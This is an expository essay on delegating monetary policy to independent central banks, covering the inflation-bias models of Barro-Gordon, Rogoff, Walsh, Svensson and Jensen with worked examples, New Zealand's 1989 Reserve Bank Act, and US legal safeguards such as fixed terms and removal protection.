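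Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Oil prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and productivity growth slowed worldwide. Officials may also have misunderstood the economy. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, doubted that monetary policy alone could bring inflation down. A central bank with this view may tolerate inflation by mistake, whereas the government in the model understands the economy perfectly and inflates anyway. Both error and temptation can keep inflation high, so inflation figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

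The fall in inflation is harder for the basic model to explain. The Federal Reserve brought inflation down sharply in the early 1980s under Paul Volcker, chairman from 1979. It said it was targeting the money supply from October 1979 until late 1982, but Barro found it hard to see in the data that money growth had become notably steadier, so there was little sign of a binding rule. Federal debt also grew faster than the economy during the 1980s, which by Barro's reasoning should have pushed inflation up. The model could still account for the fall if Volcker cared less about output than his predecessors had, or if he accepted a recession to win back people's trust.

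The recession was severe. Blinder (1984) pointed out that, given how high unemployment went, inflation had fallen by roughly as much as earlier estimates of the Phillips curve suggested. This appeared to contradict the hope that people would lower their expectations as soon as the central bank announced a credible policy, so that inflation would fall without much unemployment. The episode resembles the last row of the table, in which the government delivers low inflation to people who expected more. After a decade of broken promises, people had good reason to doubt this one. But if the theory can explain either a large or a small rise in unemployment by changing its assumption about whether people believed the policy, the size of the rise alone is a weak test of the theory.

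The Academy also suggests that the central bank reforms of the early 1990s helped keep inflation low afterwards. Those reforms cannot explain the fall in American inflation, which happened about a decade earlier. The Federal Reserve had the same legal independence in 1982 as it had under Burns.

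## Appointing a conservative central banker, and the alternatives

The Federal Reserve had changed its chairman, so the choice of official may matter as much as the choice of law. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) showed that society can gain by putting monetary policy in the hands of someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. The paper had circulated since 1982, when Volcker was still fighting inflation.

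A fixed rule would remove the need to choose a central banker, but whoever wrote it would have to foresee future conditions. Milton Friedman wanted to write constant money growth into the US Constitution. Rogoff (2021) argues in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* that this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how new ways of paying would destabilise demand for the money that central banks issue. Rogoff similarly criticises the Taylor rule, a later formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and output, because it assumed a normal interest rate that now looks too high. Officials who can revise the formula can keep it up to date, but they can also use revisions as an excuse to inflate. Someone will therefore have some discretion, and Rogoff's model concerns what that person should be like.

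### A banker who minds inflation more

A conservative central banker is an official who puts more weight on low inflation, relative to output, than society does. In the Barro–Gordon model, she minimises the same loss function as the government but with a smaller output weight, λ′, in place of λ. Repeating the earlier steps gives:

π = λ′k − λ′ε/(1 + λ′)

y = ε/(1 + λ′)

The inflation bias is now λ′k. In the running example, where λ is 0.5 and k is 4, appointing a banker with a λ′ of 0.1 cuts average inflation from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Wage bargainers know whom the government has appointed and expect less inflation, so the cut does not lower output on average. But this banker also offsets less of any shock. If a shock would otherwise lower output by 3 percent, a government setting policy itself would limit the fall to 2 percent, while the banker would limit it only to 2.7 percent.

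Society still judges the results by its own λ. Its expected loss is:

½λk² + ½λ′²k² + ½σ²(λ + λ′²)/(1 + λ′)²

Here σ² is the variance of the shock, the average of its square. The first term, which equals 4 in the example, is the loss from output being below the target on average, and no monetary policy can remove it. The second term is the loss from the bias and the third is the loss from shocks. The table uses a variance of 4, so a typical shock is about 2 percent of output.

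| Banker's output weight λ′ | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Loss from bias | Loss from shocks | Total loss, including the fixed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2 | 67% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.75 | 5.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.84 | 4.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Rogoff proved that the ideal central banker is conservative but still cares somewhat about output. If an official shares society's aims, her response to shocks is already the best one. Appointing someone slightly more conservative weakens that response, which does very little harm, and immediately reduces the bias. An official who cares only about inflation has no bias. Giving her a little concern for output brings some of it back, but a small bias does little harm because the loss depends on its square. In this example, raising her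 weight on output from 0 to 0.1 creates a loss of 0.08 from the bias but reduces the loss from shocks from 1.00 to 0.84. The best weight is about 0.08.

The banker should be more conservative when the temptation k is larger and less conservative when shocks are larger. If the variance of the shocks were 16 instead of 4, the best weight would be about 0.19.

A banker with a weight of zero does what a rule of zero inflation would require. In the example, that rule produces an expected loss of 5.00, compared with 6.67 under ordinary discretion. Discretion would do better only if the variance of the shocks were above 24.

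The economist Robert Hall, in a comment printed with Debelle and Fischer's paper, compared central bankers to judges. By the time a judge passes sentence, it is too late to deter the crime, so judges are too lenient. Appointing tough judges would help, but they might convict the innocent, just as tough central bankers neglect recessions.

The government also has to choose how tough the banker should be, rather than leave that choice to the central bank. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, notes that a conservative banker has the same reason to delegate as the government had. By her own standards, a banker with a weight of 0.1 would do best by delegating to someone with a weight of about 0.02, who would in turn prefer someone tougher still. A central bank that sets its own goals therefore ends up caring only about inflation, however much society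 cares about jobs. Walsh thinks this may help explain why central bankers were asking for mandates that mentioned only prices.

Rogoff's solution does not require measuring results or imposing penalties. But the government must know a candidate's real preferences before appointing her and then leave her alone, and a candidate who wants the job has a reason to sound tougher than she is. If the government wanted a weight of 0.1, the loss would be 5.42 if it got 0.3 and 5.00 if it got someone who cared only about inflation. With shocks of this size, it is therefore safer to appoint someone too tough than someone too lenient.

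### Charging the banker for inflation

Carl Walsh found a way to remove the bias without weakening the response to shocks. In the model in Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, the government ties the banker's reward to the inflation rate. Suppose she has society's own weight of 0.5 but also pays a charge t for each point of inflation, so that she minimises L + tπ. People then expect inflation of λk − t. With t equal to λk, which is 2 in the example, they expect none. Her choice becomes:

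π = −λε/(1 + λ)

This is the ideal rule from the Barro–Gordon model, with the full response to shocks and no bias. The expected loss is 4.67, lower than with any banker in the table. When people expect zero inflation, the first bit of surprise inflation brings a benefit of 2 per point, which the charge exactly cancels. The government doesn't need to see the shock or know as much about the economy as the central bank does, because the charge is the same whatever the shock.

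The charge becomes a payment to the banker when prices fall, and over time the charges and payments balance out. As Debelle and Fischer note, only the charge on an extra point of inflation affects her decisions, so the government can set her basic salary high enough for her to accept the job.

The scheme depends heavily on the banker's aims. If the government knows how they differ from society's, it can adjust the contract. Otherwise, she may collect the reward by keeping inflation too low. If the government offered the charge of 2 to a banker who cares only about inflation, she would make prices fall by 2 percent a year. The expected loss would be 7.00, higher than if the government had kept the decision. A conservative banker and a full charge for inflation each improve on discretion in this example, but combining them pushes inflation too low.

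Contracts of this kind have remained rare. To set the charge, a government must know λ, k and how much the banker cares about money compared with the state of the economy. Walsh adds that strong incentives suit a job with one measurable result. Central banking is close to that over the long run, when monetary policy affects little besides prices. In the short run, the central bank also has to weigh inflation against jobs, and its performance is much harder to measure. Such contracts are also politically difficult, because Volcker's pay would have risen during a severe recession, and few governments would want to defend that to the unemployed. Performance pay still has supporters, including Bholat, who in *Time to pay policy-makers based on their performance* cites central banks' failures to hit their inflation targets.

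Walsh shows that in the simple model a government can get the same result as the charge by firing the banker whenever inflation passes a critical level. The government may welcome the extra inflation once it has happened, but it can still carry out the threat with little loss if other qualified candidates are available.

### A target that the bank should miss

Many central banks already have an inflation target, and Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a target can do the same work as Walsh's contract. The government sets it below the inflation rate it really wants, by the amount of the bias. In the example the best rate is zero and the bias is 2, so the target is −2 percent. The banker then minimises ½(π + 2)² instead of ½π², plus the usual loss from output. Multiplying out the square gives:

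½(π + 2)² = ½π² + 2π + 2

The middle term is Walsh's charge of 2 per point, and the last is a constant, so it doesn't affect her decisions. The banker therefore behaves as she would under the contract, and the expected loss is again 4.67. If society's best rate were 2 percent, the target would be zero.

A target requires no payments, and Svensson considers it much easier to put into practice than a contract. The drawback is that the central bank overshoots its official target on average even when everything works as planned, by 2 points in the example. The government has to make the bank take seriously a target it does not want the bank to hit, and Svensson accepts that such a target may not be fully credible.

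The target and the contract also stop being equivalent when the banker's preferences are uncertain. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, finds that the contract then does better, because the uncertainty makes inflation vary more under a target. Suppose, in the running example, that the banker dislikes inflation 20 percent less than everyone thought. Inflation without a shock stays at zero under the contract, because the charge does not depend on how much she dislikes inflation. Under the target it is 0.3 percent, because she also cares less about reaching −2.

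Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether a central bank is trying to meet its target. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, notes that interest rates take a year and a half to two years to affect inflation, and that other events affect it in the meantime. A central bank can blame those events for a miss, sometimes rightly. He proposes that the bank adjust interest rates until its forecast for inflation two years ahead equals the target, or moves gradually towards it if the bank also wants to protect output. If the bank publishes the forecast and the reasoning behind it, people can assess today's decision without waiting two years. Rogoff comments that this requires much more openness from central banks.

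### Overruling the banker at a cost

A conservative banker does the most harm after a very large shock. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed keeping the conservative banker but letting the government overrule her at some loss to itself. Debelle and Fischer explain that in Lohmann's model the government never has to use this power. The banker responds more strongly to large shocks because she knows the government could overrule her.

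Suppose the banker's weight is 0.1, people expect inflation of 0.4 percent, and overruling her adds 3 to the government's loss. With λ at 0.5, the government benefits from overruling her only if her inflation rate is more than 2 points from the one it would choose. In a year without a shock the gap is about 1 point, so she can ignore the threat. Now suppose a shock would lower output by 6 percent. Without the threat, she would choose inflation of 0.9 percent, while the government would prefer 3.5. She instead raises inflation to 1.5 percent, just enough to keep the government from acting, and output falls by 4.9 percent instead of 5.5. This example ignores that people will foresee such responses and expect slightly more inflation on average.

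If the penalty for overruling the banker were below about 0.85 in this example, the government would gain by overruling her even in an ordinary year, and much of the bias would return. If the penalty were extremely high, the override would never affect her. A legislature can require the government to overrule her publicly, but it cannot easily set the penalty for doing so. Lohmann's later work *Why Do Institutions Matter* explains commitment through audience costs, meaning the punishment a government can expect from those who see it break with an institution.

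An escape clause works in a similar way, but a shock above a stated size triggers it, so someone has to measure the shock or at least agree that it is large enough. Rogoff argues that central banks were too slow to invoke such a clause in 2008, and that this made the recession deeper and longer.

### New Zealand's 1989 law

New Zealand came closer than other countries to putting a central banker on a contract. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the only aim of monetary policy and made the governor solely responsible for achieving it. The governor and the finance minister signed a public Policy Targets Agreement, which initially defined price stability as inflation between 0 and 2 percent. The agreement allowed exceptions for events such as natural disasters, livestock disease, changes in sales taxes and swings in world prices. Walsh notes that these were all supply shocks,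 to which a central bank in the model should respond by letting inflation move.

The law also contained an override. Brash, the governor at the time, writes in *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand* that the minister could order him to pursue other economic aims, but only publicly, and that the order lapsed after twelve months unless renewed. He expected interest rates to rise and the currency to fall if such an order were announced, leaving the minister with nothing to gain at the next election.

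People have described the law both as a Rogoff appointment and as a Walsh contract. *Transparent Monetary Policy*, a history of the policy, describes the law as hiring a banker averse to inflation. Reddell (2015), in *Time to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank*, finds two separate worries behind the law. Roger Douglas, the finance minister, asked officials for something "Muldoon-proof", referring to Robert Muldoon, who had been both prime minister and finance minister before him. The people reforming the rest of the public service worried that officials would serve the public badly unless they had clear goals and could lose their jobs.

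The penalty under New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 was dismissal, rather than a financial penalty for each point of inflation. The governor's pay was to be agreed with the minister after consultation with the bank's board, according to a passage of the Act quoted in Croaking Cassandra's *Splashing the cash at the Reserve Bank* (2017). Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, argues that the best dismissal rule sets an inflation limit that moves with supply shocks and with errors in measuring inflation, and that the Act had essentially this structure. Its weakness was that the government and the governor could renegotiate the target, which tempted the government to set the limit too high.

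Inflation stayed within the range from 1991 until June 1995, then reached or slightly exceeded the upper limit, and in 1996 the bank expected a peak of 2.6 percent. The outside members of the board formally reviewed Brash's performance twice and cleared him both times. He thought it helped that he had kept policy tight since 1994 and had been more pessimistic about inflation than most forecasters. The agreement required him to run policy "with the intention" of staying in the range, so missing it did not automatically mean dismissal. The minister accepted the board's judgement on condition that inflation came back down fairly soon.

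In practice, then, the contract depended on whether Brash had tried hard enough, whereas Walsh had proposed a fixed penalty for a measured result. This was probably fairer, given how long interest rates take to work, but it left room for argument. Walsh had already noted in 1995 that the bank was judging itself by "underlying" inflation, which it expected to peak at 1.9 percent while the ordinary index rose by more than 3 percent. Reddell asks the more awkward question of why a minister who tolerates too much inflation would ever dismiss a governor for delivering it.

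It is hard to tell how much the law itself achieved. Inflation had been falling before Parliament passed it, and Brash acknowledges that other countries reached low inflation without such dramatic reforms. Surveys that Walsh cites suggest that people lowered their expectations only after inflation had come down. But another study he cites found that the public's forecasts moved closer to the central bank's after the Act.

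Reddell argued in 2015 that it was too risky for New Zealand to give so much power to a single unelected official. In 2018, Parliament amended the law so that a committee, rather than the governor alone, would make decisions. The finance minister has the final decision on changes to the committee's remit (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, *Supporting New Zealand's economic stability*). The government therefore still sets the goal, but committee members are harder to hold individually responsible for inflation than a single governor was.

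### When the bias varies

Walsh's charge works so well because the bias in the basic model is the same every year. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, examined what happens when wage bargainers learn something about a shock before signing contracts. Suppose they hear that expensive oil will lower output by 2 percent. Output will then be 6 percent below the target instead of 4, so they expect the government to inflate by 3 percent instead of 2, and they set wages to match. The extra inflation doesn't raise output because they had already expected it.

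A fixed charge of 2 would leave inflation of 1 percent in the bad year, and a 1 percent fall in prices after equally good news. The ideal charge would be 3 in the bad year and 1 in the good year, but the contract would have to specify how the charge changes with every kind of news. If the government can't write such a contract, a conservative banker is useful again, because she reacts less to shocks that people foresee.

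Suppose the shock variance is 4 and people can foresee half of it. A fixed charge combined with a banker who shares society's aims gives an expected loss of 5.08. A smaller fixed charge of 0.76 combined with a banker whose weight is 0.19 reduces the loss to 4.91, while the best possible rule gives 4.83. The banker with a weight of 0.19 is less conservative than the one with a weight of 0.08 who is optimal under Rogoff's model in the original example, because the charge already removes the average bias.

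The bias can vary for other reasons. In *Feasible Mechanisms for Achieving Monetary Stability*, another Bank of England paper, it varies because officials dislike high real interest rates. In Svensson's work, it varies when a fall in output or a rise in unemployment persists into later years. A fixed target or charge then removes only the average bias. A target that moves with the state of the economy removes the rest but still leaves inflation too variable. Svensson finds that giving this moving target to a conservative banker achieves the best rule.

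Even with no average bias, discretion can produce a worse response to shocks than commitment would. Economists call this stabilisation bias. In *The stabilisation problem*, Lees applies Rogoff's approach to this bias in New Zealand, looking for the weights that a government should write into its contract with the central bank.

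## Whether delegation removes the problem or only moves it

A conservative banker or an inflation contract lowers expected inflation only if the government leaves the arrangement alone afterwards. Bennett McCallum questioned whether governments would do so in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). Once people have agreed on wages, a government that wants surprise inflation also wants to cancel the contract that prevents it. McCallum concluded that such contracts do not overcome the motive for breaking a promise of low inflation and "merely relocate it".

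In the running example, Walsh's charge of 2 per point of inflation leads people to expect no inflation. If the government then drops the charge, the banker, who shares society's aims, chooses inflation of 1.33 percent. The government gains 1.33, as much as it would have gained by breaking a promise of its own. Wage bargainers can foresee this, so they expect 2 percent inflation from the start, and the contract achieves nothing.

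The other fallacy in McCallum's title is the belief that an unconstrained central bank must create too much inflation. McCallum, in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, suggests that the Federal Reserve would have preferred average unemployment of 4 to 4.5 percent over 5.5 to 6 percent if this brought no inflation, but maintains that officials can choose not to pursue the lower rate. His two arguments together pose a dilemma for advocates of contracts. If central bankers can restrain themselves, they don't need a contract, and if they can't, the government that enforces the contract has the same weakness.

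McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, still recommends either an independent central bank with a clear rule or membership of a monetary union that has one. His dilemma also leaves out the case of a government that would like to undo the arrangement but judges that the consequences would be too damaging.

### How much undoing the arrangement must cost

The government will cancel the contract unless it would lose more by doing so than the 1.33 it would gain. If it would lose more, people can safely expect low inflation. Nobody can measure these losses for a real country in the model's units, but the test still helps to compare arrangements. The table gives the government's gain from overturning each of three arrangements after it has seen the year's shock. An arrangement survives only if the government would lose more than this by overturning it.

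| Arrangement | No shock | Shock that would lower output by 3 percent | Shock that would lower output by 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 1.33 | 4.08 | 8.33 |
| Conservative banker with a weight of 0.1 | 0.85 | 2.41 | 4.77 |
| Banker with society's aims and a charge of 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The government is most tempted to break the fixed rule during a slump, because the rule forbids any response. The banker under contract already responds to shocks as the government would, so a slump does not make the contract more tempting to break. Moving the problem from a rule to a flexible institution can therefore make it smaller, even though the temptation in an ordinary year is the same.

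Some economists thought McCallum's objection applied only to contracts. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, quotes Alberto Alesina's view that dismissing a conservative banker is harder than going back on an announcement. Rotondi replies that if institutions are hard to change, that difficulty protects a contract as well. In the example, the conservative banker is harder to protect in a slump than in an ordinary year.

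### Jensen's model

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, models the objection formally. The government announces a charge for inflation, fᵃ, and people agree on wages. The government then sets the actual charge, f, and the banker chooses inflation. Changing the charge adds ½φ(f − fᵃ)² to the government's loss, so a larger φ (phi) means a larger loss from any given change. Jensen calls these losses reappointment costs, though they cover any change to the banker's terms.

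Once people have agreed on wages, the government prefers this charge:

f = φ(1 + λ)fᵃ / [1 + φ(1 + λ)]

This is always less than it announced. People foresee the cut, and the government allows for that when it makes the announcement. Without shocks, inflation is then:

π = λk / [1 + φ(1 + λ)²]

The next table applies these formulas to the running example.

| Cost of changing the charge, φ | Charge announced | Charge imposed | Inflation | Total loss |
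|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 4.20 |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Delegation reduces inflation in this model, but it removes the bias completely only if the cost of changing the charge is infinite. This is because Jensen makes the cost depend on the square of the change, so a very small cut costs almost nothing and the government always makes some cut. If any change carried a fixed cost, as in Lohmann's model, a cost above 1.33 would be enough to remove the bias completely.

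Real arrangements probably involve both kinds of cost. Dismissing a governor is conspicuous whatever the reason. But a government can also loosen a target slightly, as New Zealand's could by renegotiating with the governor, or fill the next vacancy with someone more lenient.

Jensen's second, more surprising result is that delegation can weaken a government's incentive to keep its promise. A government that cares about the future may keep its promise for fear of losing people's trust. Suppose that after a broken promise, people expect the discretionary outcome for one year and then trust the government again. Without delegation, the government gains 1.33 by breaking its promise and loses 2 the following year, so it keeps the promise if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. With delegation and a φ of 1, the gain falls to 0.53, but the loss falls even further, to 0.62,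 because delegation makes a year without trust less harmful. To keep its promise, the government must now value next year at least 87 percent as much as this year.

Driffill and Rotondi describe a way around this result in *Appendix to 'Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation'*. The government announces a harsher charge than the one it then imposes. Suppose it announces 2.5 and everyone expects it to impose 2. Inflation is zero, and the planned cut causes the government a loss of about 0.13 a year. A further cut now adds a larger loss, because the loss rises with the square of the total change. The gain from cheating falls to 0.21 and the later loss from cheating is 0.49, so the government need value next year only 42 percent as much as this year. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, which sets out the same scheme, concludes that delegation can bring zero inflation to economies that could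 not otherwise sustain it. The scheme is hard to imagine in practice, because a government would have to break part of its promise every year without weakening people's belief in the rest.

Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, takes the objection further. He argues that the government would not choose the best contract even at the outset, because that contract is no more consistent with its incentives than the best policy was. In the running example, if changes cost nothing, the only charge the government would never want to change is zero. Bilbiie finds that making changes costly only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to them. He sees this as a reason to rely more on the central bank's independence and reputation, and less on government-written contracts.

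### Where the cost comes from

Rogoff discussed the objection almost a decade before McCallum published it. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper he presented in 1986, he explained that his model simply assumes a legislature can commit itself for a short time. He wrote that one could not lightly dismiss the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" and that the government would overrule it as soon as their interests differed. He also admitted that economists had no fully satisfactory theory of how legislatures make even short commitments.

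A short commitment may be enough, because surprise inflation raises output only until people renegotiate their wages. If wage agreements last a year and repealing the central bank's law takes two, everyone will have signed a new agreement that allows for the repeal before it takes effect. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argued similarly, in a reply to McCallum that Rotondi quotes, that changing the institution needs to be costly only within the period that existing wage and loan contracts cover.

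The same reasoning explains why a legislature might reappoint a banker it complains about. During her term, it wishes she would cut interest rates. When the term ends, it is choosing who will control policy in the next period, and a conservative banker will keep expected inflation low. The law therefore has to protect her mainly between appointments. A government that can pass a law in a few weeks, or frighten her into changing course without one, has much less reason to wait until her term ends.

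Legislative delay also requires someone who wants to cause it. In the basic model everyone has the same interests, so once wages are set, everyone would vote to overrule the bank. Rogoff points out that nobody in a unanimous legislature would use the procedures for stalling a bill. He thinks an explanation has to include the people who lose from surprise inflation, such as creditors.

According to Rotondi, Adam Posen found that independence alone did not make a central bank's promise to reduce inflation credible, and argued that independence needs a coalition in society, above all in finance, to defend it. Alesina disputed the evidence. Low inflation may also enlarge the coalition, since more people will hold bonds and pensions that pay fixed sums. But if the government has issued many of those bonds, it gains more from inflating, so its temptation to do so can grow as the coalition does.

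Publicity makes interference riskier for a government, because voters and investors can punish it when they see it. It also reduces what the government gains, because anyone who can still change a price or a wage will do so on hearing that the central bank governor has gone. Brash was counting on this reaction to deter an override in New Zealand.

Several economists have argued that moving the problem helps because institutions are easier to observe than policy. Outsiders may not know whether a rise in inflation was an honest response to a shock, but they can read the law that governs the bank. According to Rotondi, Berthold Herrendorf found that public terms of delegation can make a government's commitment credible for this reason, as did Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine in joint work. Jensen objected that they had assumed the transparency their results depended on. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff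 similarly worried that a government could secretly compensate a banker for the penalties she incurs by inflating. The argument therefore works better for open dismissal than for private pressure.

### When several bodies must agree

Political institutions can do much to make delegation hard to reverse. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo answer McCallum by showing that these institutions can slow the rewriting of a contract, reduce the gain from it or prevent it entirely. The treaty behind the European Central Bank is an extreme case, because changing it requires unanimous consent.

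A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy, such as a second legislative chamber or a coalition partner. Having more veto players does not by itself protect an agency from being overruled. Suppose two parties must both agree to overrule a conservative banker who places a weight of 0.1 on output, and people expect inflation of 0.4 percent. One party places a weight of 0.5 on output and would gain 0.85 by overruling her. If the other party's weight is 0.1, it already has the policy it wants and refuses. If its weight is 0.4, it also wants more inflation, so its veto does not protect her.

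In *The limits of delegation* (2003), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage distinguish credibility from stability. Several veto players can make any policy hard to change, including a bad one, so checks and balances alone do not make a promise of low inflation believable. Whether they do depends partly on which policy stays in force if the veto players disagree, who can propose policies, and whether an independent agency already makes the decision. If the central bank is independent, its decision stands when politicians disagree.

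Their evidence from central banks supports the predictions that, where there are several veto players, delegation is more likely to increase credibility and politicians are less likely to replace the governor. Both effects are stronger where the veto players' preferences are further apart, as in the example. This pattern is expected if the difficulty of undoing delegation matters, because the same central bank law should then protect the bank less in a country where one party controls everything. But countries with many veto players also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot rule out every other cause.

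In *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, Keefer and Stasavage (2002) argue that veto players are crucial to the effectiveness of an independent central bank but should not affect that of a fixed exchange rate. Veto players therefore seem to help mainly by protecting the bank, rather than by making governments more trustworthy in general. But a veto player who can block a self-serving override of the bank can also block an override after a very large shock, when the government should have that power, according to Lohmann's model.

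### When political pressure varies

A cost that is high enough in most years may be too low just before an election or during a budget crisis. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, study a central bank under political pressure that varies over time and that only the bank observes. When pressure is high, the bank puts more weight on output. It still wants low inflation in future periods, as society does, but no court or legislature can force it to keep inflation low. It is restrained only by how its choice today will affect later policy and expectations.

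If an outside body could enforce policy perfectly, inflation would stay at zero whatever the pressure on the bank. If nobody could enforce it but everyone could see the pressure, the best arrangement would allow just enough inflation to keep the bank willing to cooperate, and a bad year would have no lasting effect. But the pressure is hidden, so a bank could exaggerate it to excuse more inflation. Halac and Yared show that the best arrangement is then a cap on inflation. The bank may choose inflation below the cap when pressure is low, and stays at the cap when pressure is higher. Under extreme pressure it may break the cap, and people then expect high inflation in the next period.

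If the bank breaks the cap on inflation, the punishment is a period in which inflation must reach a set minimum before the cap returns. Forcing inflation too low would also hurt, but a bank under pressure would refuse to do that, while it needs less persuasion to inflate. The bank stays under the cap to avoid the high-inflation period, and if it does enter one, it meets the minimum so that the cap will return.

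Whether a bank should ever break the cap depends on how common extreme pressure is. If it is common, the best cap is loose enough for the bank to respect every time. If it is rare, a tight cap that the bank occasionally breaks is better, because it keeps inflation lower in most years and punishment is seldom needed. An occasional burst of inflation can therefore occur under the best available arrangement, and does not prove that the arrangement has failed. Halac and Yared note that the resulting pattern of high, variable and persistent inflation resembles the record of emerging economies, but they did not estimate the model, and poor policy without any such arrangement could produce a similar pattern.

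Insulation helps in this model by limiting the pressure that reaches the bank. If no pressure reaches it, a cap of zero is self-enforcing. But a government can break the law that insulates the bank, and Rogoff thought it plausible that reputation must ultimately sustain any rule, even a constitutional one. He suggested that a society could strengthen a monetary rule by linking it to other commitments, so that breaking one would endanger the rest.

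Delegation can make an inflation promise credible, but only if the government would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain. Suppose a government would gain 1.33 by breaking its own promise and lose only 0.5. It would break the promise. If it instead had to dismiss a governor, defy a court and lose a coalition partner, the loss might rise to 2, and it would keep the promise. A government that already controls its courts and legislature may still lose only 0.5 after creating an independent central bank, and wage bargainers would have no more reason to believe its promise than before.

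## Fixed terms, removal protection and other legal safeguards

A legislature can make it harder to interfere with an agency by writing safeguards into the law that creates it. Each safeguard blocks some kinds of interference and leaves others open, so most independent agencies have several. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law in the United States, long shared several safeguards, including a rule that the president could not dismiss their leaders over policy disagreements. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection at the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* but kept it at the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*.

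### Long and staggered terms

The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, and the FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The president nominates them and the Senate must confirm them. Officials with long terms seldom have to think about reappointment. A governor who has served a full fourteen-year term cannot be reappointed, so she has no reason to please the president to get another term.

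Staggered terms spread out the vacancies. One Federal Reserve governor's term ends every two years, so a president fills two of the seven seats in four years if nobody leaves early. A president who serves eight years fills four seats, a majority, but gets the fourth only about a year before leaving office. Seats on the FTC turn over faster. One term ends in each of five successive years and none end in the next two, so an average of 5 × 4/7, or about 2.9, of its five seats open up over four years.

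| Arrangement | Seats a president fills in four years if nobody leaves early |
|---|---|
| Seven seats, staggered fourteen-year terms (Federal Reserve) | 2 of 7 |
| Seven seats, staggered seven-year terms | 4 of 7 |
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms that all end together | None or all 7 |
| Five seats, staggered seven-year terms (FTC) | 2, 3 or 4 of 5 |

Early departures give presidents extra seats to fill. Lisa Cook, the governor in *Trump v. Cook*, joined the board in 2022 to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's unfinished term. A year later President Biden nominated her for a full term, which runs until 2038. A president can also try to create vacancies by pressing governors to resign. Long terms make a vacancy more valuable because the replacement serves out the rest of the term. A replacement for Cook in 2025 could have served for more than twelve years.

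### Committees and party balance

A president who wants to control an agency has to win over or replace a majority of its members if a committee runs it, but only one person if it has a single head. At the Federal Reserve, the committee that sets interest rates has twelve votes, seven for the governors and five for presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, whom the US president does not appoint. A president who appoints two new governors in four years therefore fills only two of the twelve votes.

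However, a president who gained a majority of the Federal Reserve's seven governors could also influence the five regional bank presidents who vote alongside them. Justice Thomas lists suspending or removing regional bank officers among the board's powers in his *Cook* dissent, and four governors could in principle use that power to put pressure on the five. A president can also influence a committee through its chair. He can choose a new FTC chair from among the commissioners whenever he likes, and President Trump did so on the first day of his second term.

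Some agencies also limit how many members can belong to one party. No more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may come from the same party, although the Federal Reserve has no such rule. The limit keeps a president from filling every seat with members of his own party, but three votes are enough to decide a case. The minority can object publicly and explain what the majority is doing, which helps outsiders notice interference but doesn't stop it. A president can also leave the minority's seats empty. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, which left only Republicans.

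Congress could strengthen the minority by changing the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or requiring more than a simple majority. If the FTC could act only with four commissioners present, a president who fired both members of the other party would leave it unable to act. That would deter a president who wanted to use the agency, but help one who wanted it to stop working. It would also let the minority block ordinary business by staying away.

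### Control of money

A legislature that votes on an agency's funding each year can punish the agency without dismissing anyone, as Congress can with the FTC. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget and pays for it from its own income, so Congress can't respond to high interest rates by threatening to cut the Fed's staff. Congress can still change the law that allows this, but it would have to act openly and, if the president objected, with enough votes to override a veto.

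A ban on lending to the government guards against a different danger, that the government will order the central bank to create new money and lend it to the government. A government with that power has no need to influence votes on interest rates. Hamilton's plan for a national bank included an early version of this safeguard, a limit on loans to the United States. The European Union's treaty goes further and forbids the European Central Bank and the national central banks to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. The Federal Reserve may buy federal bonds only in the open market.

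A central bank that is banned from buying bonds directly from the government can still lawfully buy them from investors, which weakens the ban. Investors lend to the government more readily when they expect to resell the bonds to the central bank. The government must still find a private buyer first, and the central bank decides whether to buy at all. The ban's value therefore depends on whether the central bank's decision-makers can refuse to buy.

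### Why dismissal matters most

The other safeguards do little if the president can dismiss officials at will. Chief Justice John Roberts points out in *Cook* that a fixed term then sets only the maximum time an official can serve. A president could replace all seven governors in his first year, subject to the Senate's consent, instead of two in four years. If his appointees already held three seats, he would need to dismiss only one governor to gain a majority.

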